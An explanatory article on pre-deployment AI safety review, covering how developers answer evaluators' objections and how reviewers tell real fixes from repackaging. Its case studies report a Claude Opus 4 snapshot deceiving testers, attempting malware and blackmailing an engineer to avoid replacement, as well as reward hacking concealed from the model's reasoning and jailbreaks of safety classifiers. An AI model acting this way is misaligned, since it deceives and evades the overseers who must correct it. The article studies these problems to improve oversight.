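# Resubmission after rejection in pre-deployment AI safety review

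## How AI models are reviewed before release, and what can follow an objection

In pre-deployment AI safety review, people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before release. Reviewers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They also try to get past the model's safeguards and look for signs that it deceives the people it works for. The practice is only a few years old and still depends mostly on voluntary agreements between developers and a handful of testing organisations.

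When a reviewer isn't satisfied, the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards, run more tests, rewrite its argument, or ask someone else to decide whether the reviewer was wrong. Any of these may be reasonable. But a second attempt can look better only because the developer has learned what the reviewer wants to read, and the reviewer needs some way to tell when this has happened. How hard that is depends first on what the developer hands over, who examines it, and what anyone can do about a bad result.

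### From access to verdict

A developer makes a submission to an evaluator, an outside body that may be public or private. The submission consists of the model, the conditions in which the developer plans to deploy it, the safety claims, the evidence, and the argument linking the evidence to the claims. An objection is the evaluator's stated reason for not accepting the submission. A resubmission is the developer's return after an objection with the same model or its successor. In an appeal, the developer offers nothing new and asks someone else to decide whether the evaluator erred on the existing record.

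The most demanding document in a submission is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer claims that its model can't carry out a serious network attack unaided, the evidence might be that the model failed a set of practice attacks. The argument must then show that the practice attacks were no harder than real ones and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out everything the model could do. A reviewer can accept every test score and still reject the case, for instance because the testers gave the model too few attempts.

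Most developers publish a system card, which describes a model's tests, results and safeguards, but not all write a full safety case. The system card usually appears on the day of release, too late for an outside reader to affect the decision. In a risk report, a developer goes further and argues that a particular danger is acceptably low, as Anthropic did in 2025 for sabotage by its own models.

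A review starts with the developer and the evaluator agreeing on how long the evaluator gets access, whether it may test a version without safeguards, and whether it can see the model's written reasoning or the developer's internal documents. The evaluator then runs its tests, often on an early snapshot because the developer is still training the final model. The released model can therefore differ from the one reviewed even when nobody has objected to anything. Next, the evaluator shows its findings to the developer, who can correct mistakes, dispute the method or fix problems the tests found. The last step is the decision to release, which the developer makes itself in most reviews.

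### Who can object, and with what force

METR, a private nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, is best known for measuring how much work AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, in London, tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue goals of their own while hiding this from the people in charge. Both examine unreleased models only by agreement with the developer. If either objects to a release, it can tell the developer and, as far as the agreement allows, the public, but it can't stop the release. A developer that goes ahead despite a published objection will have to explain itself to customers, staff and governments. But a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions doesn't have to invite it back.

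More private review is planned in the United States. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January, and said they would aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments covers what a company should do if its auditor objects.

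Governments have evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It isn't a regulator and has no statutory power to hold a model back. Its influence comes from its technical skill and the government's attention to its findings.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The briefing also notes that those agreements left out some frontier developers and made no provision for telling the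 public about the tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, so more developers are now covered. However, the policy researcher Michelle De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. If so, outsiders would learn of a CAISI objection only through the developer or a leak.

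The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is unusual in that it oversees general-purpose AI models under a law, the EU's AI Act. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Signatories with the most capable models give the AI Office a safety and security report on each one by the time it goes on the EU market. They can submit the report on release day and don't have to wait for a response, so this isn't an approval procedure. But if a developer's own assessment finds the risk unacceptable, the code requires the developer to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add mitigations, and then repeat risk identification, analysis and acceptance.

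The Act sets out what can happen when the Commission itself objects to a model. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a Union-wide risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigations. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Since August 2026, a developer that ignores a request has risked a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

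Of the arrangements now in force, only the EU's has public rules that set out what follows an outside evaluator's objection. But Article 93 has no test for whether a mitigation offered by a developer removes the cause of the concern, and no limit on how many times the developer may offer one.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, the main process for reviewing AI models before release in the United States shifted from CAISI's voluntary testing to one run by the security agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after postponing an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that the period for voluntary review had shrunk from 90 days in the earlier version to 30 in the signed order.

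Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sixty days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark was to measure what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it first.

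CAISI has no role in this process, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out, although the agencies must consult its parent, NIST. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a reviewer could not use this process to object that a model deceives its users or is too capable in virology.

The order gives the government access to a model for up to thirty days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Axios misread this as access before public release. The order has no rule for the period between the release to trusted partners and the public release, and that gap mattered within the month.

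If the benchmark is classified, a better score on resubmission could reflect real improvement, because developers can't train a model against test items they have never seen. But a developer who doesn't know what the model did wrong will struggle to fix it, and the agencies are to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". De Mooy proposes following the example of export controls, where the government has long published thresholds (bit lengths for encryption, performance figures for hardware) and kept its methods of assessment classified. Developers would know which abilities trigger a review, while the test items stayed secret.

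The order does not address objections. It does not list possible findings, set a deadline for the government to reach one, or provide a procedure for a second review after a developer changes its model. Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

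The framework might fill these gaps, but the public can't check. The White House announced on time, at the start of August, that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Only participating companies may read it, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, which lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, starting with which models the framework covers.

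Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, sued on 1 September to enforce a freedom of information request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The best evidence of how the government uses its position predates the framework. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had told the government about its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and had meant to open the model to everyone that day. Instead it gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company wrote, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created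 a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general availability. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The early access described in the order comes before a model's release to trusted partners. But OpenAI's trusted partners already had GPT-5.6 when the government's request held up the next stage of release, for which the order has no rule.

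The White House describes a much smaller role for itself than OpenAI does. Officially, the framework is voluntary and the order disclaims any power to license, so the government formally had nothing to approve. That is hard to reconcile with the government giving a green light. Officials may have seen themselves as offering advice that OpenAI was free to ignore, but the public record doesn't settle this.

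Neither the government nor OpenAI has published an objection, so outsiders can't tell whether the model changed during those twelve days. The government may have found a specific weakness, which OpenAI repaired and officials then tested. Or officials may only have wanted to give network defenders time to prepare, with no change to the model.

### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. It cites a sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's most capable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to stagger its launch. The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they do, because every developer has now seen what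 may happen to a company that displeases the government.

The law weighs against this reading. De Mooy explains that an executive order can't create new mandatory rules unless it draws on powers Congress has already granted. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as stopping short of licensing or preclearance. The briefing lists as one of the scheme's weaknesses that major developers might decline to take part.

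Both sides can be right, since one is describing the law and the other the incentives. The evidence on incentives is decent but not overwhelming. OpenAI certainly changed its launch on request, because the company announced it. The think tank infers that OpenAI did so out of fear, but offers no statement from the company to support this. The *Lawfare* article that makes the same case is by the same author, Adam Conner, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence. The newsletter Transformer is a more independent source. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

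The label matters less for resubmission than what the system lacks. A real licensing authority normally has to decide by a certain date and give reasons, and the applicant knows what to change. De Mooy would have the government choose from a closed set of outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a bounded delay pending more evidence
- restriction under a named legal authority

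Each would come with written reasons. If the period ended without a decision, the developer could go ahead. The third and fourth are the most relevant here because a developer could answer either with new work, which a reviewer could then compare with the written reasons.

### Proposals for a statutory system

Several bills in Congress would give review a legal basis. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), duties would grow with the size of the developer and include model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors also wanted uniform national standards instead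 of differing state laws.

Trahan has since released a revised version of the bill without Obernolte's formal backing. In early December, Hashim and colleagues compared it with two newer bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

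| Bill | Who tests | What a developer must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal or external deployment |

Under any of these bills, an objection could block a model's release, which no American evaluator can do today. The developer would then need to know what would lift the block. Under the SAFE AI Act, it could try to show that the model now meets a federal standard. The revised FRONTIER Act has no such standard, so much would presumably depend on how each verification organisation understood its job. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would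 wait eighteen months.

Anthropic's own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, is a company document and has no legal force. The original FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had gone no further as of September, according to the legislation-tracking database LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

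## What separates a genuine fix from repackaging

Almost every resubmission differs from the original, so the reviewer needs to know whether the difference bears on the objection. A genuine fix removes the cause of the objection, so the improvement also holds in cases the developer hasn't seen. Repackaging changes the wording, framing or presentation but leaves whatever the reviewer objected to the same. A change to the model, its deployment conditions or the evidence is material if it could alter the reviewer's decision. A material change justifies another review, but it may fall short of a fix, and the reviewer may still raise the same objection.

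### Comparing submissions part by part

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Scope covers both the system and its setting, such as whether anyone with a free account can use it. It helps to separate system and setting when comparing two submissions, because a developer can change who gets access overnight without changing the model. That leaves five parts to compare: the model, the deployment conditions, the claims, the evidence and the argument. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model, whereas adding a separate program to screen users' requests changes the deployment conditions. Adopting a stricter security standard, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, also changes the deployment conditions.

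The reviewer can set the resubmission beside the original and mark which parts have changed.

| Response | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Model or deployment conditions, and the evidence about them | Usually the claims |
| New evidence | Evidence, and the argument that uses it | Model, deployment conditions, claims |
| Narrower claim | Claims, and sometimes deployment conditions | Model, and usually the evidence |
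| Clarification | Wording, to settle what a claim or argument means | Model, deployment conditions, evidence |
| Reframing | Argument, emphasis or standard of comparison | Model, deployment conditions, evidence |

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't take over a company network unaided, but the reviewer's testers see it succeed in two runs out of ten. Retraining the model would be an attempt at a fix. Testing the model on twenty more networks would produce new evidence. The developer could narrow the claim to networks with active defenders, or clarify that "unaided" means without human help after the first instruction. It could also reframe the result by reporting that the model failed in 80% of runs.

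None of these is the right response to every objection. Safety engineers call an objection to a safety case a defeater, and *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording one. The form's possible responses include changing the design, limiting the conditions of use and adding an independent source of evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example in which one doubt might lead to new claims, another to new evidence, and a third might turn out not to apply.

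The argument deserves as close a comparison as the other parts, because a developer can make a case look stronger by leaving steps out. Some safety engineers estimate overall confidence in a case by giving each claim a probability and multiplying the probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an invented example in which a developer promises to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The promise depends on the claims that monitoring will detect the attack within a day (probability 0.6), that staff will update the safety case within five more days (0.9), and that they will then shut the model down within another day (0.8). The product is 0.43, before accounting for any doubt about the links between evidence and claims. If the developer leaves out the monitoring claim, the figure rises to 0.72, even though the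 monitoring is no more reliable. A reviewer who sees higher overall confidence in a resubmission should therefore check first whether any claims have been removed.

### What the objection is about

The same response can settle one objection and leave another untouched, so the reviewer has to be clear about what was wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an influential paper on building and challenging safety cases, separates evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence too weak to support it. The reviewer of a resubmission may therefore object that the system is unsafe or that the evidence is too weak. In practice, a claim may also be too unclear to test, or the reviewer and developer may agree about the risk but disagree about how much is acceptable.

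Rewording can't answer an objection that the system is unsafe. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the developer must either refute such an objection with evidence or change the argument or the system. Until then, the claim is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it. New evidence can be enough, but only if it shows that the reviewer's finding was mistaken. If the testers had accidentally left a password exposed on the practice network, the developer could point this out and repeat the test without it. Showing that the model failed to break into twenty other networks would not refute the two successful runs. Changing only the argument can also work if the new argument doesn't depend on the claim that the reviewer disproved.

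When the evidence is too weak, an unchanged model with new tests is a proper answer. How much the tests add depends on how different they are from the old ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a formula for this, where C is the claim, E₁ the first evidence and E₂ the second:

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence in the claim. It is large when the new result would be likely if the claim were true but was otherwise hard to predict from the first result. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true after the first round of tests, and the developer reruns the same tests and the model passes again. If a second pass was 95% likely with the claim true and 90% likely with it false, the reviewer's confidence should rise only to 61%. If the developer instead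 runs a new kind of test, which the model had a 90% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false, a pass should raise confidence from 60% to 90%. Both resubmissions contain new results, but only the second gives the reviewer much reason to change the verdict. New tests can also be irrelevant. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists fallacies of relevance among its flaws, where material seems related to the main claim but doesn't directly support it.

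If a claim is unclear, the reviewer should want it reworded. "The model is safe for cybersecurity work" could mean that the model can't attack a network, that it refuses to, or that somebody would notice if it did. A developer that picks one of these meanings and says how many attempts it allowed has given the reviewer something to test. The clearer claim may be false, but that would be a new objection. A reviewer's objection can also be vague. Gohar and colleagues found several objections in the safety-case literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". Nobody can tell whether a resubmission has answered an objection like that.

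Better measurement may not help when the dispute is over how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. A reviewer might believe the developer's estimate and still think that limit is too lax. The developer then has to defend the limit or reduce the risk to a level the reviewer accepts. Regulators usually set such limits, but where developers choose their own, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess that choice.

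"I'm not convinced that this model is safe" could express any of the four objections, so a developer that receives only this sentence can pick whichever is easiest to answer, perhaps in good faith. Reviewers can prevent this by writing down which kind of objection they are making and what they saw.

### Causes and symptoms

The international quality standard ISO 9000, as quoted by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes a correction, which eliminates a detected fault, from a corrective action, which eliminates the fault's cause so that it doesn't come back. FDA training material gives the example of a misspelled word on a slide. Changing the word is a correction, while a corrective action might be to find out why nobody had proofread the slides.

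In software security, attackers take advantage of narrow fixes. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), by Google's research team Project Zero, found that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public. Zero-days are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker has a patch. In the first half of 2022, about half were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, a figure that Beer (2022) quotes from a talk by a colleague, Maddie Stone. These are shares of detected attacks, so they don't measure what share of patches is incomplete. In two of the cases that Stone (2022) describes, in Windows and in the browser project Chromium, the vendor had blocked the route that the demonstration attack took, and attackers then reached the same flaw by another route.

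AI training can hide a symptom in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. A small training run, not part of any released model, put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the omissions. A reviewer who had objected to hacking and then checked only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

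Some responses remove only part of a cause. Gohar and colleagues fill in one of their forms for a small drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. In mixed visibility the sensors gave conflicting readings and the drone switched between "avoid" and "ignore", which delayed its evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. Gohar and colleagues attribute this to the way the system combines sensor data, which makes shared errors worse if the sensors are badly calibrated. Their proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That should help with glare, but it doesn't fix the bad calibration. They rightly treat the remedy as partial, listing the failure of several sensors at once as a remaining risk, noting that some drones can't use the remedy, and keeping the objection open.

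A reviewer would therefore like the developer to explain why the failure happened, as well as show a better test result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar point about aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in testing. But AI developers often can't explain a failure, because nobody understands in detail how large models work. When they can't, the best available sign that the cause is gone is improvement on cases the developer didn't have when it made the change.

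### Why the definition ignores intent

Research on how people respond to automated decisions suggests defining repackaging by whether the underlying system improved, not by whether the submitter meant to fool the reviewer. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a company that screens software engineers by their open-source contributions. Applicants who learn of this contribute more, which raises their predicted skill. The paper calls this improvement if contributing also makes them better engineers, and gaming if it raises only the prediction.

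Formally, Miller and colleagues compare the average true quality of the applicants after they respond to the rule with the average before:

I = E[Y after the response] − E[Y before]

Here Y is the quality the decision-maker cares about. A rule encourages improvement if I is greater than zero, and gaming otherwise. In AI review, Y would be the safety of the system, and the prediction would be the reviewer's verdict. Motive doesn't appear in the formula, and adding it would not help tell improvement from gaming, because in this model every applicant wants a favourable decision with the least effort or expense.

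A developer's motives don't determine whether its fix is genuine. A company that cares only about its launch date may remove the cause because that is the easiest way through review, while a conscientious team may patch the one failure it knows about and sincerely believe it has finished. Stone, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities* (2021), explains narrow security patches by saying that most security teams have limited time and resources, and that if their priorities and incentives are also flawed, they check only the specific flaw in front of them. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which writing a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has built. This can happen without anyone meaning to deceive.

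Intent does matter for other purposes. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer strategically omits or misclassifies objections so that its case looks robust. A reviewer who catches this has good reason to check the developer's other claims more carefully, and perhaps to ask for penalties. But whether the developer was honest doesn't determine whether the model is safe.

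Defining a fix by its effect requires the reviewer to know what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships behind it. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) adds that the domain knowledge needed to separate improvement from manipulation is often unavailable, and models the two as occurring together. A resubmission can likewise contain both, such as a retrained model that is safer and a summary that exaggerates the improvement.

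More encouragingly, Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on a symptom can still produce improvement if changing the cause along with the symptom takes less effort than faking the symptom alone. So a reviewer with an imperfect test can still get genuine fixes by making a superficial response harder than a genuine one.

### Five hard examples

Suppose a developer leaves a model unchanged but adds a monitor, a program that watches users' requests and blocks dangerous ones. If the reviewer had objected that the public could get help with chemical weapons through the service, this may be a genuine fix, because the objection concerned the service as a whole. If the reviewer was worried that someone might steal the model, the monitor doesn't help, because a thief wouldn't run it. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call on developers to report tests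 from both before and after they add safeguards. They illustrated this with four models of the time, using chemistry questions mild enough to get past the safeguards as a stand-in for tests without them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar scores of 70–75%. But when the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Safeguards can evidently change what users get from a model a great deal without reducing its knowledge. A developer that relies on a monitor should therefore stop claiming that the model lacks the dangerous ability and argue instead that users can't access it.

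A claim narrowed to fewer users needs a matching change in the deployment conditions. If a developer says that only vetted security researchers will use the model but leaves sign-up open to everyone, it has changed only the wording of its claim. Closing sign-up and vetting applicants may resolve an objection about misuse by the public, but not an objection that the model deceives its users, since vetted researchers are as exposed to that as anyone. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case state in advance which changes would require an updated case, and they give wider access as an example. Without such a statement, a developer could get approval for a hundred users and then open the model to millions without another review.

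Changing a risk threshold after seeing the result is usually repackaging. In their illustration, Bowen and colleagues counted a model as highly knowledgeable if it scored above 60% on the chemistry questions, a threshold they said was arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and fell below it. A threshold of 50% would have put it above, and a threshold of 80% would have classed all four models as less knowledgeable, with no change to any of them. The exception is when the developer has a reason for the new threshold that doesn't depend on its own score, such as an experiment showing that people with help from a model at that level still can't make the weapon. The reviewer should treat that as new evidence about what the score means, and the new threshold would then have to apply to every developer's models. If the original objection was that the threshold was too lax, a stricter one directly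 answers it.

If a developer resubmits a rejected model and changes only the version name, all five parts are the same and the objection still applies. More often the developer has also retrained the model a little. The new name doesn't show how much the model has changed, so the reviewer has to compare the two versions directly. Gohar and colleagues recommend linking each objection to the version in which the reviewer found it, so that a later reviewer can see what to check again. Buhl and colleagues would presume a system unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. On that principle, the old objection stands until the developer shows that the retraining removed its cause. Retraining can also undo an earlier fix, so an objection that the developer has answered for one version may need another check in the next. Stone describes flaws in Windows and in Apple's browser engine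 WebKit that the vendors had properly patched but later changes reintroduced.

The last example is a safeguard that the developer trained only on the failure in the reviewer's report. The model has changed, so this isn't repackaging. But if the model now refuses the reported request and complies with a close variant, the safeguard is a narrow patch rather than a genuine fix. Stone describes a similar patch in Apple's iOS, where attackers could overflow a block of memory by supplying a bad value for its size. Apple added a check for values that were too large, but not for values that were too small. The reviewer shouldn't dismiss the safeguard just because the developer trained it on so few examples. A model that learns to refuse one request sometimes also refuses others like it, and then the developer has a genuine fix, perhaps by luck. The reviewer can test for this by trying requests that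 weren't in the report.

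## Objections and answers in AI reviews so far

The public seldom learns whether anyone has tested a developer's fix on cases outside the reviewer's report. In eight cases from 2025 and 2026, developers or evaluators published enough to trace an objection to its answer. All eight involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and the developer usually wrote the main account.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

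Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions, and in a few tests it tried to write self-spreading malware or fabricate legal documents. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, publicly or internally.

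Anthropic published this advice, with an explanation, in the model's system card in May 2025. Early snapshots were far too obedient to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message, and would readily plan terrorist attacks if instructed to there. Anthropic thought this explained most, but not all, of what Apollo saw. In most of its tests, Apollo had instructed the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic had also accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the dataset, made several other rounds of changes, and concluded that it had largely fixed the obedience problem.

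The obvious check was to repeat Apollo's tests, but Anthropic said it had no results from them for the final model. As far as the system card shows, Apollo never tested the released version. Based on similar scenarios of its own, Anthropic believed the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

This looks more like a genuine fix than most of the later cases do, because Anthropic identified a plausible cause, addressed it and saw improvement. But Anthropic also chose the tests, and the same system card gives some reason for doubt. In a scenario where the model could avoid replacement only by blackmailing an engineer, Opus 4 chose blackmail more often than earlier models had. It did so in 84% of runs even when told that its replacement shared its values. Neither this scenario nor Anthropic's other tests can show how the released model would have done on Apollo's tests. No one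 outside the company knows whether the deception that obedience didn't explain persisted.

In April 2026, OpenAI had Apollo test a checkpoint representative of the final GPT-5.5 model and compare it with an earlier one. That is closer to what Opus 4 needed, but a model may behave better in a retest than it would elsewhere if it recognises that it is being tested. In 22.1% of samples, GPT-5.5's written output showed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment test, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4.

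### METR and gpt-oss

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer has to answer objections before release. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card for its gpt-oss models that it can't add safeguards or withdraw access afterwards. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be dangerous in biology and hacking, to test whether a malicious user could push the model past the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. It asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the experiments.

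METR didn't test the model itself or judge whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI's guidelines limited reviewers to recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk and that the company could carry out within fourteen business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
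|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The discrepancy may come from an urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining the others, and METR's post describes only the urgent recommendations individually.

Several of the adopted changes improved the evidence. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which measures how well a model spots errors in laboratory procedures, so a misleading score on it could decide whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on this test. An earlier version had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. The correction lowered the scores, which suited OpenAI, but OpenAI also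 followed METR's advice to train the dangerous version of the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, which would tend to raise scores.

In the urgent recommendation that remained open, METR asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The two answers are compatible if the thresholds are one input to a broader judgement, but METR had no way to check whether they were.

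Rules of this kind can matter a lot. In June 2026 METR estimated the length of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

METR checked OpenAI's answers by reading the published paper and didn't run the new experiments itself. It published its review in October 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval. OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential, asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version. METR did so, and says its conclusions didn't change. The reference concerned the criteria for High, the one urgent matter that METR thought unresolved, so readers lost a comparison of the two versions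 on that point.

### Government testers in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI have worked with developers in repeated rounds of testing. The testers get past a safeguard, the developer changes it, and the testers try again. They look mainly for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that works for a single request.

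AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers, which are automated systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and test with parts of the protection switched off.

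AISI could still find universal jailbreaks near the end, but by then it needed sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. This is good evidence that they improved against more than the reported attacks, because AISI kept looking for new ones. The evidence would be better with figures, such as the hours AISI needed per jailbreak in May and in August.

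CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. CAISI had early access but attacked the released product, and found two flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could use it to control the computers the agent could reach and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. It doesn't say whether CAISI tested the fix, or whether the fix removed the flaws or only stopped them from being used together.

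Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company patched weaknesses that let hidden instructions fool the early classifiers. When the testers disguised harmful exchanges well enough to build a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. That comes much closer to removing a cause than a patch does, although the company published no results for new attacks of the same class. By September 2025 the testers had also built an automated system that produced another effective universal jailbreak, and Anthropic was still using it to improve the safeguards.

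### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

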